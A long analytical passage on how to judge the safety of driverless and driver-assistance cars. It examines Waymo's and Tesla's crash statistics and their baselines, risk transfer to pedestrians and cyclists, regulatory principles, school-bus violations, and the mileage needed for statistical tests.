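The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best outside check so far, and its 81% fall in injury crashes is very close to Waymo's 82%. Part of that agreement is a coincidence, because the study's rates for both Waymo and human drivers are less than half of those on the hub. The study is also not wholly independent of Waymo, since its crash descriptions and mileage come from the company, and two of the researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such comparisons. Teoh and colleagues ask the government to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, which would at least remove the reliance on voluntary figures.

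The problem is worse for other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because its competitors publish little or no mileage data. Someone crossing the road in front of another company's driverless taxi therefore has no comparable statistic to go by.

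## Choosing the comparison: driver-assistance statistics

Tesla publishes crash rates mainly for cars with somebody at the wheel. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In spring 2026, according to the news site Electrek, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. By those figures, the collision rate with FSD on was about 88% lower.

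Much of that difference has little to do with FSD. Teslas are newer than most American cars, and nearly all Teslas can brake automatically in an emergency even when a person is driving. Tesla also publishes comparisons that remove some of these differences, and most of them show a smaller benefit.

### What Tesla counts as a major collision

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, defines major and minor collisions by what happens to the Tesla. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. It is minor if no restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

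Counts of airbag deployments miss most pedestrians who are hit. Tesla's count of minor collisions can miss them too, because a person is so much lighter than a car that the impact slows the car very little. If a 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, the car slows by 50 × 75 / 2,075, or about 1.8 km/h. Hard braking at the same moment would slow it by roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total of about 7 km/h is below the 8 km/h threshold for Tesla's count, so the crash could kill the pedestrian and not be counted even as a minor collision.

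Tesla comes close to acknowledging this on its methodology page, where it notes that the federal database of fatal crashes includes some "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". Tesla doesn't name the object types, but pedestrians and cyclists are obvious candidates. People on foot therefore can't work out their own risk from Tesla's collision rates, whatever baseline those rates are compared with.

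### How the benefit shrinks

Tesla has two baselines besides the American average. One is its early cars, which lack active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The other is newer Teslas that have those features but are being driven without FSD. The table combines the spring figure for FSD with the baselines published in February in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

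| Baseline | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| American average | 660,000 | 1.52 | 88% lower |
| Early Teslas without active safety | 855,000 | 1.17 | 84% lower |
| Newer Teslas with active safety, FSD off | 2.2 million | 0.45 | 58% lower |
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.3 million | 0.19 | |

The average car has 1.52 collisions per million miles, a Tesla with FSD off has 0.45, and a Tesla with FSD on has 0.19. About 80% of the gap between the average car and a Tesla on FSD therefore exists even when FSD is off. Miles per collision give the opposite impression, because most of the increase from 660,000 to 5.3 million comes between FSD off and FSD on. Waymo recommends reporting crashes per mile for this reason.

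Even a comparison with newer Teslas driven with FSD off isn't quite fair, because drivers use FSD more on highways, where collisions are rarer. Highways make up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles in the dashboard's North American data for January to October 2025. FSD's overall rate of major collisions is 61% below the manual rate. But at the manual rates for each type of road, FSD's miles would have produced about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

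Tesla drivers in Europe have fewer collisions than those in North America. At the European rates for manual driving, applied to FSD's mix of roads, the expected number of collisions falls to about 435 and FSD's advantage falls to 12%. On highways, FSD's collision rate and the European manual rate are nearly equal. The comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage because it was used on North American roads, among the other drivers there. It still matters to European regulators because the new system would have to match European drivers on European roads.

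More recent data from Europe favour FSD more strongly. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million km that European customers drove with FSD, against 627 in 1,296 million km of manual driving in Teslas with active safety. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times fewer crashes. After adjustment for FSD's larger share of highway driving, manual driving would be expected to produce about 41 collisions over the same distance as FSD, which is 3.4 times as many and makes the reduction with FSD 70%. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, the 95% range for that reduction is wide, from about 48% to 85%. The counts probably include minor collisions, since the manual rate is nearly three times the rate of major collisions in Tesla's European data for 2025.

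A closer baseline doesn't always reduce the reported benefit. Tesla also compared lane changes with and without FSD in cars that had the same hardware and whose owners had enabled the software. Minor collisions per lane change were 99% lower with FSD on highways and 95% lower on other roads. But lane changes are a small part of driving, and FSD may change lanes at easier moments than drivers do.

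### Which question each baseline answers

The American average is useful to someone who wants to know what happens when a Tesla on FSD replaces a typical car. It is much less useful to a buyer comparing new cars, because almost any new car would do better than a fleet whose average age is over 12 years. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, suggests that a buyer who wants automated driving should compare FSD with a rival such as General Motors' Super Cruise, but Tesla does not publish that comparison.

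Tesla considers its early cars the best stand-in for the average vehicle, because they are about as old as the average vehicle and record airbag deployments the same way its newer cars do. Comparing newer cars with them could also help an owner who is thinking of replacing an early Model S. But this comparison can't separate the effect of FSD from that of automatic braking, stronger bodywork or anything else Tesla has improved since.

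A driver who already has a newer Tesla and is deciding whether to switch FSD on needs a comparison with FSD off on similar roads. For an American driver, the best available figure is the 49% reduction, not the 88% reduction. A pedestrian needs to know how many people the same cars hit per mile with FSD on and with it off, on streets where people walk. None of Tesla's baselines provides this, because Tesla's crash count leaves out many crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian.

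### Koopman's objections and Tesla's reasons

Koopman reviewed an earlier version of Tesla's report, from November 2025, and concluded that it showed nothing useful about FSD's safety in practice. In that version, Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles per major collision with FSD on, 5 million for newer Teslas with it off, and 1.5 million for the American average. FSD therefore looked 5.9 times safer than the average car but only 1.8 times safer than a newer Tesla with it off.

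Koopman also objects that the American average counts a different event from Tesla's own figure. Tesla takes the average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and many of those crashes don't set off an airbag. Tesla replies that this sample comes closest in severity to its own major collisions, since most crashes in the wider police sample only damage property. But the federal data also include a separate category for airbag deployments, according to a June letter to the regulator published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla's safety figures inflated about threefold. Dividing FSD's eightfold advantage by three gives about 2.7, close to the 2.4 from comparing FSD with newer Teslas.

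Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which Tesla says allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that a startled driver can take much longer than five seconds to react, so some crashes that began with FSD may be counted as manual. Each of these would both lower the FSD total and raise the manual total, though nobody outside Tesla can say how many there are.

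The most severe crashes can also be missing from both counts if they destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla doesn't report deaths separately. It says this is because a car's computer can't record whether somebody died. Koopman doubts this reason is good enough, because manufacturers have to report deaths to the regulator anyway.

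Drivers may use FSD for easier miles, which is the most important objection for someone deciding whether to switch it on. Koopman mentions reports that the software turns off in sun glare, when people also find driving difficult. Tesla accepts that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It calls the results observational associations, which is much more cautious than its method page's claim that the improvement is "clear and undeniable".

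Two of these objections, the age of the average car and the mismatch between towing and airbags, affect only the comparison with the American average. The five-second window and the easier miles also affect the comparison with Teslas driven with FSD off. To account for the whole 49% fall, they would have to make manual driving look about twice as dangerous as it is on the same type of road. That is possible. Tesla's figures still make some benefit more likely than none, but they are a poor guide to its size.

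### Risk subsidy

Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for a case in which one safety feature hides the harm that another feature causes. Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to a car, which prevents many crashes, and then adds automated steering, which causes some. The car is still safer than the average one without automatic braking, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise it as safer, even though turning on the automated steering makes it more dangerous.

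A 2023 analysis by Goodall estimated that early users of an automation feature had a crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, after adjusting for differences in driving. Their cars still had a much lower crash rate than the American fleet, which had fewer active safety features.

Tesla's baselines show how an advertisement could hide an increase in collisions. Suppose FSD raised the rate of major collisions in newer Teslas by 11%, from 0.45 to 0.50 per million miles. The rate would still be 67% below the American average, and the company could present that as a large improvement. Tesla's actual figures show fewer collisions when FSD is on, but a reader who saw only the comparison with the average car couldn't tell whether FSD had raised or lowered the rate.

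A risk subsidy also affects people outside the car. In the invented case, they would be better off if the owner kept the automatic braking and left the automation off. A regulator could require automatic braking alone, so it should compare the automated car with the same car without automation.

### What European regulators have on pedestrians and cyclists

The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had done so by June. Approval across the European Union depends on a vote by the member states. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next discussion has moved to 15 December. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says that a vote could take place at that meeting and that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

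Tesla's public evidence for the regulators doesn't report harm to vulnerable road users separately. The dashboard divides collisions by severity, region, type of road and year, but not by the kind of person hurt. The newer European figures in Alvarez's account don't show who was hurt either. Regulators may have seen more, since Tesla asked to keep its European safety file sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026).

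Pedestrians and cyclists do appear in Tesla's tests on fixed routes through six European cities. A test counts as a failure if the safety driver has to take over. This happened in 161 of 47,474 tests at pedestrian crossings, 10 of 7,108 where the car had to yield at a cycle lane and 5 of 4,202 where it had to yield at a pavement. Tesla classes none of the failures as safety-critical. The tests are good evidence that FSD usually gives way, but they can't show how often it would hit somebody if an ordinary owner were supervising it instead of a trained driver.

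Tesla also reports that its engineers drove about a million miles in Europe with no collisions "due to FSD performance". European customers driving manually would be expected to have about one major or minor collision over that distance, so having none is very weak evidence that FSD is safer. The wording also allows for collisions that Tesla blames on somebody else.

In one of its requests to the regulators, Tesla asks that FSD be allowed to exceed the speed limit it has detected when the surrounding traffic is faster. This would directly affect people outside the car. In support, Tesla examined 680 moments when FSD was above the detected limit, and found that it was faster than the median nearby vehicle in only 12. That may reassure other drivers, for whom a large difference in speed is dangerous. It is less reassuring to pedestrians, because being hit by a car at a given speed is just as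 harmful when other cars are going equally fast.

### Tesla's robotaxis

FSD's collision rates measure the software and a supervising driver together, so they don't apply to Tesla's robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat. In Austin, a Tesla employee initially rode along to monitor the car. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counts 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or about one per 57,000 miles.

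The claim in the title compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles of human driving, but the two figures count different events. Of the five most recent crashes, two involved a robotaxi backing into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph, which can't produce the speed change of 8 km/h (5 mph) that Tesla requires for a minor collision, and another was a collision with a truck at 4 mph. A fair comparison would leave out such crashes or use a human baseline that includes them, so the "4x" is no more reliable than Tesla's own comparison with the American average.

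One report in the record is a reason not to ignore slow crashes. Tesla listed a 2 mph crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then changed the report to say that somebody went to hospital. Outsiders can't investigate further, because Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes. The federal regulator also doesn't require companies to submit their mileage. Senator Markey's office complains about this in its letter and asks the regulator to require mileage and to collect reports of dangerous incidents with pedestrians and cyclists, including those that don't end in a crash.

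### Miles, trips and residents

Even with the right baseline, a crash rate per mile is an incomplete measure of risk. Passengers choose trips, and a robotaxi often has to drive some distance empty before a trip begins. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Tech Brew, 2026).

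Suppose a taxi drives three empty miles to pick up a rider, then carries them five miles. If its crash rate per mile is 18% of the human rate, as Waymo's is for injury crashes, those eight miles carry as much risk as 1.44 miles of human driving. The expected number of crashes is therefore 71% lower than if the rider had driven the five miles, although the reduction per mile is 82%. The rider is exposed to the taxi's risk only for the last five miles, while other people on the street are exposed for all eight.

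A city council would need the crash rate per resident, which is crashes per mile multiplied by miles driven per resident. If a new service halves crashes per mile but doubles the miles driven, residents are in as many crashes as before. This measure includes people who never use the service, and it is the only one of the three that rises when cheap, convenient taxis put more cars on the road.

### How much extra travel would cancel the benefit

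Waymo argues on its safety page that because its cars have over 80% fewer crashes, total miles driven would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. The conclusion may well be right, but the calculation is wrong, because at a crash rate 80% lower, people would have to travel five times as many miles to have the same number of crashes.

Write *h* for the human crash rate, *M* for the miles Waymo drives, *r* for Waymo's crash rate as a share of the human one, and *s* for the share of Waymo's miles that replace human driving. Waymo's cars cause *rhM* crashes and remove *shM*, so the change is

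*hM*(*r* − *s*)

With *r* at 18%, total crashes fall only if more than 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles people would otherwise have driven. The rest are new car travel, such as empty miles, trips passengers would have made by bus or on foot, and trips they wouldn't have made at all.

Waymo's 80% figure is roughly the share of its own miles that can be new travel before crashes rise, not how much all driving could grow. If Waymo added 1% to a city's traffic without replacing any human driving, crashes would rise by about 0.18%. If it replaced every human driver, total miles could grow to about five and a half times today's level before crashes increased.

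The table applies the formula to Waymo's record, with 183 injury crashes against 1,024 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replaced human driving | Effect on injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 841 fewer |
| 50% | 329 fewer |
| 18% | Almost none |
| 10% | 81 more |

Waymo's published figure of 841 fewer crashes is therefore correct as a comparison over equal distances. Using it to estimate how many crashes the service has prevented requires assuming that every Waymo mile replaced one driven by a human.

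The calculation also assumes that the human miles Waymo replaces would have had the same crash rate as the streets in Waymo's benchmark, which excludes freeways, where driving is safer per mile. If the replaced trips would have been on roads with half the crash rate, the threshold doubles to 36%. The threshold would be lower if Waymo mainly replaced drunk or tired drivers. The formula also ignores any effect of extra traffic on crashes between other cars.

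Waymo compares its service to human ride-hailing, so some of its miles replace human driving. If 40% of rides replace a car trip of the same length, and passengers are on board for 60% of the miles, then 24% of the miles replace human driving. This ignores the empty miles of any human taxis that Waymo displaces. Injury crashes would still fall, but by about 63 instead of 841.

Because Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash, the threshold is about 8% for injury crashes with pedestrians and 52% for rear-end injury crashes. If 24% of miles replaced human driving, there would be about 15 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians but about 47 more rear-end injury crashes.

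## Checking whether risk has moved to another group

If only 24% of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, its taxis would make pedestrians safer, but other motorists would be in more rear-end crashes than before. A change that lowers one party's risk and raises another's is a *risk transfer*. It can happen whether total harm rises or falls, so an analyst has to check each party separately.

### The group-by-group test

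The analyst divides each party's risk with the system by its risk under whatever the system replaces. A ratio above 1 means that the party is worse off. The analyst never averages the ratios, so a large gain for passengers can't cancel a loss for cyclists. If some ratios are above 1 and others below, risk has moved from one group to another. If every ratio is below 1, every party is safer, even if some gain more than others.

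The table returns to the example with 10,000 occupant deaths and 1,000 pedestrian deaths a year, and adds a second invented system.

| | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | |
| System A | 9,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 0.90 and 1.10 |
| System B | 9,300 | 980 | 10,280 | 0.93 and 0.98 |

System A shifts risk onto pedestrians, while System B makes everybody safer, though pedestrians gain little. Choosing B over A would mean 180 more deaths in total. Waymo's published rates per mile fall for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so far suggesting unequal gains, as under System B.

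A group's share of the remaining harm can rise while its risk falls, so a rising share isn't by itself evidence that risk has moved to that group. Suppose 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians die in a town each year, and a new system cuts those numbers to 16 and 12. Pedestrians now make up 43% of deaths instead of 20%, but their risk has fallen by 40%.

Some objections to a system are not about risk moving to another group. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. The system easily passes the test for pedestrians as a group, but people would object to the lawbreaking, which needs a separate rule. In a harsher example from Koopman, American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on marked crossings near schools. Here risk has moved to children,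 because the 10,000 deaths exceed the 7,522 pedestrians of all ages killed by human drivers in 2022.

### Earlier evidence from road safety

Economists studied risk transfers between road users long before there were self-driving cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) examined the American standards of the 1960s, which required features such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the standards. Peltzman argued that better-protected drivers take more risks, and estimated that this cancelled almost all the benefit. In the national figures over time, occupant deaths were lower than they would otherwise have been, and pedestrian deaths were higher. Comparisons between states didn't show the same shift.

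Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's data mixed cars that had to meet the standards with vehicles that didn't. Graham and Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's finding depended heavily on the form of the equation. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws saved occupants, and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. These studies give strong reason to doubt that drivers cancel out the whole benefit. Peltzman was still right to count pedestrians separately, since a total for all road users could have hidden a rise in pedestrian deaths.

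The evidence on vehicle weight is stronger, and in this case risk moves to others even if nobody drives differently. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) found that, for a struck car of a given weight, the risk of a death in that car was 40 to 50% higher when the vehicle that hit it was 1,000 pounds heavier. A heavier car does protect the family that buys it, but partly by shifting risk to whoever they collide with.

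For decades, the American government's star ratings scored how well a car protected the dummies inside it and gave buyers no sign of the danger to pedestrians. The European programme has tested what happens to a pedestrian since 1997. In November 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to add tests of automatic braking for pedestrians and of how hard a car's front end strikes them. In 2025 it postponed the start by a year, to cars of model year 2027. The results don't count towards the stars, so a car can earn five stars without protecting pedestrians well.

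### Rules proposed for automated vehicles

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission (2017) set out two rules that concern total harm. The second rule makes a positive risk balance a condition of licensing, and the third accepts the remaining risks as long as the balance is positive. The ninth rule protects particular people, but only in a crash that the car can no longer avoid. It forbids offsetting one victim against another, and says that those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. It also allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, so the matter remains partly open, as Koopman and Widen note.

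Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to follow the ninth rule. Once a crash looks likely, the software may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it must not endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. It couldn't swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. But most risk transfers don't involve such a choice. For example, a car that habitually passes cyclists a little too closely will hit more of them over millions of miles, even though its software never selects a victim.

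The European Commission's expert group addressed this statistical kind of transfer in 2020. Its first recommendation, which is worded almost the same as the group-by-group test, is that no category of road user should face more harm than under human driving, even if total harm falls. Its fifth is that automated vehicles should also help correct existing inequalities in risk, for example by giving cyclists more room. A system that mostly benefited its own passengers could meet the first recommendation but not the fifth.

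In Britain, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart advised in 2022 that automated vehicles shouldn't shift risk onto vulnerable groups. They also consulted on three overall standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Opinions were divided, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now requires a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to match careful and competent drivers and for roads to become safer overall, but neither aim refers to particular groups.

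The Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principles 7 and 8 cover safe behaviour around vulnerable road users and emergency services. Lightwood (2026) announced the draft to Parliament on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, and comments were due by 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

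The word "disproportionate" weakens the sixth principle considerably. It could mean an increase too large for the benefits that come with it, or one larger than other groups face. On either reading, a small rise in risk for cyclists might be acceptable. The department is stricter in its commentary in *Automated vehicles*, where it writes that the overall improvement "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups". But the minister need only have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle, so even the stricter wording wouldn't automatically block an authorisation.

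Koopman would require both a positive risk balance and that no identifiable group of road users suffers a "substantive" increase in risk. This approach, which sets a threshold for each thing that matters and accepts any design that meets them all, comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it *satisficing*. Far exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another.

| Proposal | Total harm | Harm to each group |
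|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Must be lower than with human drivers | No limit on statistical transfers; no sacrifice of uninvolved people in a crash |
| EU expert group, 2020 | Must not rise | Must not rise for any category of road user |
| British draft, 2026 | Must fall | No disproportionate increase |
| Koopman | Must not rise | No substantive increase |

The European rule is the clearest of the four, but compliance with it is also the hardest to show, because no amount of data can rule out a very small increase in risk. Koopman's wording and the British draft allow for that problem, but neither gives a number for the largest acceptable increase.

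### Whether waiting costs lives

Requiring more than a fall in total deaths could delay a system that would save lives. *The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation (2017), compared putting automated vehicles on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, starting early saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

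The model counts total deaths, so it can't show who gains and who loses, but it still raises a serious objection to the group-by-group test. If System A is ready today and System B needs another year of work, refusing A results in 900 more deaths overall. Koopman answers that a system doesn't have to be perfect to meet the thresholds, and that there is no reason to delay it once it does. This answers the objection only if the system can meet the thresholds soon.

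In practice an operator can often stop the transfer of risk without keeping the whole fleet off the road. If the danger is to schoolchildren, it could suspend service for three hours on each of 180 school days, which is about 6% of the hours in a year. The share of rides lost would be somewhat larger, since few people take taxis at four in the morning, but still far smaller than the loss from waiting a year. Koopman and Widen similarly argue that people will object to a recurring pattern of deaths that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths fall. Kalra and Groves have the stronger case when no such partial remedy exists.

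Early deployment can also transfer risk over time. If cars start out more dangerous than human drivers and improve through experience, people on the road today face extra danger so that later road users will be safer. Koopman and Widen point out that anyone defending this has to decide how heavily to discount benefits that are both distant and uncertain. Kalra and Groves avoid the worst of the problem by starting with cars that are already 10% safer, at least in total. (Whether one party may have to bear risk for another at all is an ethical question that the arithmetic can't settle.)

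### School buses

American law generally requires drivers to stop while a school bus with flashing red lights picks up or drops off children. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed an empty Waymo going around a bus that had its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and the Austin school district documented 19. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a student was still in the road during one of the Austin violations.

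The cause, at least at first, was a software fault. Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. But the Austin school district said there had been five more incidents in November after Waymo announced changes, and it wanted the taxis off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply.

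NHTSA reopened the question in November 2026 with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate, and NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The update clearly didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The count could be higher after the update even if the rate fell, because most of the school year came after 17 November and people were by then looking for violations.

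Waymo points out that nobody was hurt when its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Because there were no injuries, its injury statistics can't show whether children who take the bus are in more danger than before. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, calculated for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

The human rate is not zero. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, and four other vehicles drove past. The Waymo sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, the Waymo drove on, and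 the car behind followed it. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people.

The preliminary account doesn't give a probable cause, but it shows why testing the software alone would miss part of the risk. A child at the kerb is exposed to the whole service, including the person in Michigan. Buses with stop-arm cameras already record violations by every kind of driver, and Waymo's logs could supply the number of buses its cars met. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers depends on comparing violation rates, and a list of violations isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

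### Blocked emergency vehicles

The 74 reports from San Francisco of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews pose a similar problem, since crash records don't include such delays. To check whether risk has moved to the people waiting for help, the city would have to compare the delays per emergency call caused by driverless cars with those caused by human drivers, who also block streets.

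Koopman and Widen add that 11 of the 74 incidents (15%) happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district that also has some of the most emergency calls in the country. If 15% of the city's calls came from there, the taxis would be no more likely to obstruct a call there than elsewhere, though residents would still have more of these incidents on their streets than people in other districts. The reports also predate 2024, so they are poor evidence about the taxis now on the road.

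### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision using video. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five, ran between it and the SUV in front, and entered the opposite lane, where the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

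KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's claim that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. Waymo also says, based on its own peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if Waymo is right, the girl was better off with a computer driving. The Robot Report notes that this is hard to verify because Waymo hadn't released a video.

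That comparison starts when the child appears, with both drivers already doing 17 mph. Koopman criticises models of this kind because a careful driver may slow down before there is anyone to brake for, as many people do beside a queue of cars outside a school. The girl was hit in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Waymo's figures show the car braking from 17 to 6 mph, a difference in squares of 289 − 36 = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires a difference of only 225, so a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just short of her. This estimate is rough because it relies on Waymo's speeds and assumes constant braking.

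NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the agency's investigation, which will examine whether the car used appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA has not published a conclusion, and the NTSB hasn't named a probable cause.

This one collision can't show whether Waymo puts children at more or less risk than human drivers do. KQED counts it as the second recorded contact between a Waymo and a child. By Waymo's definition, it belongs among the seven pedestrian injury crashes in the company's record, a category that groups a nine-year-old with adults.

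### How many miles the test needs

The rule of dividing three by the human rate, to find how far a company must drive without a death, comes from a short calculation. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of no deaths in *m* miles is

*e*^(−*λm*)

This falls to 5% when *λm* is about 3, so a system as dangerous as human driving would drive 3/*λ* miles without a death only one time in twenty. If a company's system drives that far with no deaths, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate as high as the human one.

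Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, so the company would need 3 × 74 = 222 million miles. Pedestrians make up roughly a fifth of American deaths, or about one every 370 million miles, so the requirement for pedestrians alone rises to about 1.1 billion miles.

| Group's share of road deaths | Miles per death with human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths |
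|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74 million | 222 million |
| 20% | 370 million | 1.1 billion |
| 2% | 3.7 billion | 11 billion |
| 0.2% | 37 billion | 111 billion |

Even if Waymo's vehicles had been involved in no deaths over 271.3 million miles, that distance would be enough to assess the risk to road users as a whole but only about a quarter of what is needed for pedestrians. For a group that accounts for 2% of deaths, it would provide almost no evidence. The distances needed are based on the national average for all roads. Fewer miles would be needed for pedestrians on city streets, where they account for a larger share of deaths.

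A system can also fail this test while being much safer than human drivers. One that killed half as many pedestrians per mile would have only a 22% chance of completing the 1.1 billion miles without a death. A single death raises the distance needed to about 1.8 billion miles. The company would have to plan for about 7 billion miles, and allow for up to 12 deaths, to have an 80% chance of showing that such a system is safer. Failure to show that a system is safer for a small group is therefore very weak evidence that risk has moved to that group.

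Koopman and Widen give a rate for Britain of one death per 192 million miles. At that rate, the basic requirement is 576 million miles for everybody and 2.9 billion for a group that accounts for a fifth of deaths. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target partly because early deployments will be too small to yield significant results. It prefers to judge behaviour, such as whether a car anticipates hazards and gives way.

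The formula also favors automated vehicles too much because it assumes that deaths are independent. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a fleet shares one computer driver. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update or a power cut affecting traffic lights could cause many crashes at once. A new version of the software may also drive differently from the one that covered most of the miles.

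### What can be tested for a small group

Analysts can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than deaths. Waymo's benchmark predicts 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, or one per 2.9 million. At that rate, a little under 9 million miles without such a crash would be enough, less than a hundredth of the distance needed for deaths. However, injuries may predict deaths poorly, and Koopman and Widen consider the question unsettled.

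For schoolchildren, a study could count how often vehicles illegally pass a stopped school bus. Suppose one in a hundred human drivers who encounter such a bus passes it. A fleet could show that it does better with 300 encounters and no violations, which a large operator might record in weeks. The study would still have to argue that fewer violations mean fewer injured children, but that is much easier than arguing from a few deaths.

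The choice of groups needs as much care as the choice of event. Koopman and Widen list road workers, older people, children, people with impaired sight or mobility, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. If an analyst tests 20 groups that are all as safe as before, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look worse off. A critic who searches the records long enough will find a group that looks worse off, and a company can avoid finding one by testing only large categories. Naming the groups before looking at the results limits both practices. A pattern that turns up later, as the school bus violations did, is a reason to collect new data on the affected group.

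For each group, the result can be that its risk has risen, that its risk hasn't risen by more than a stated amount, or that there is too little data to show either. Companies are tempted to report the third result as "no significant increase". For a group with 2% of road deaths, that phrase would be true of almost any system after 271 million miles, even one that had doubled the group's risk. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths in the group is 0.07 at the rate for human drivers and 0.15 at twice that rate, so the most likely number is zero in both cases.

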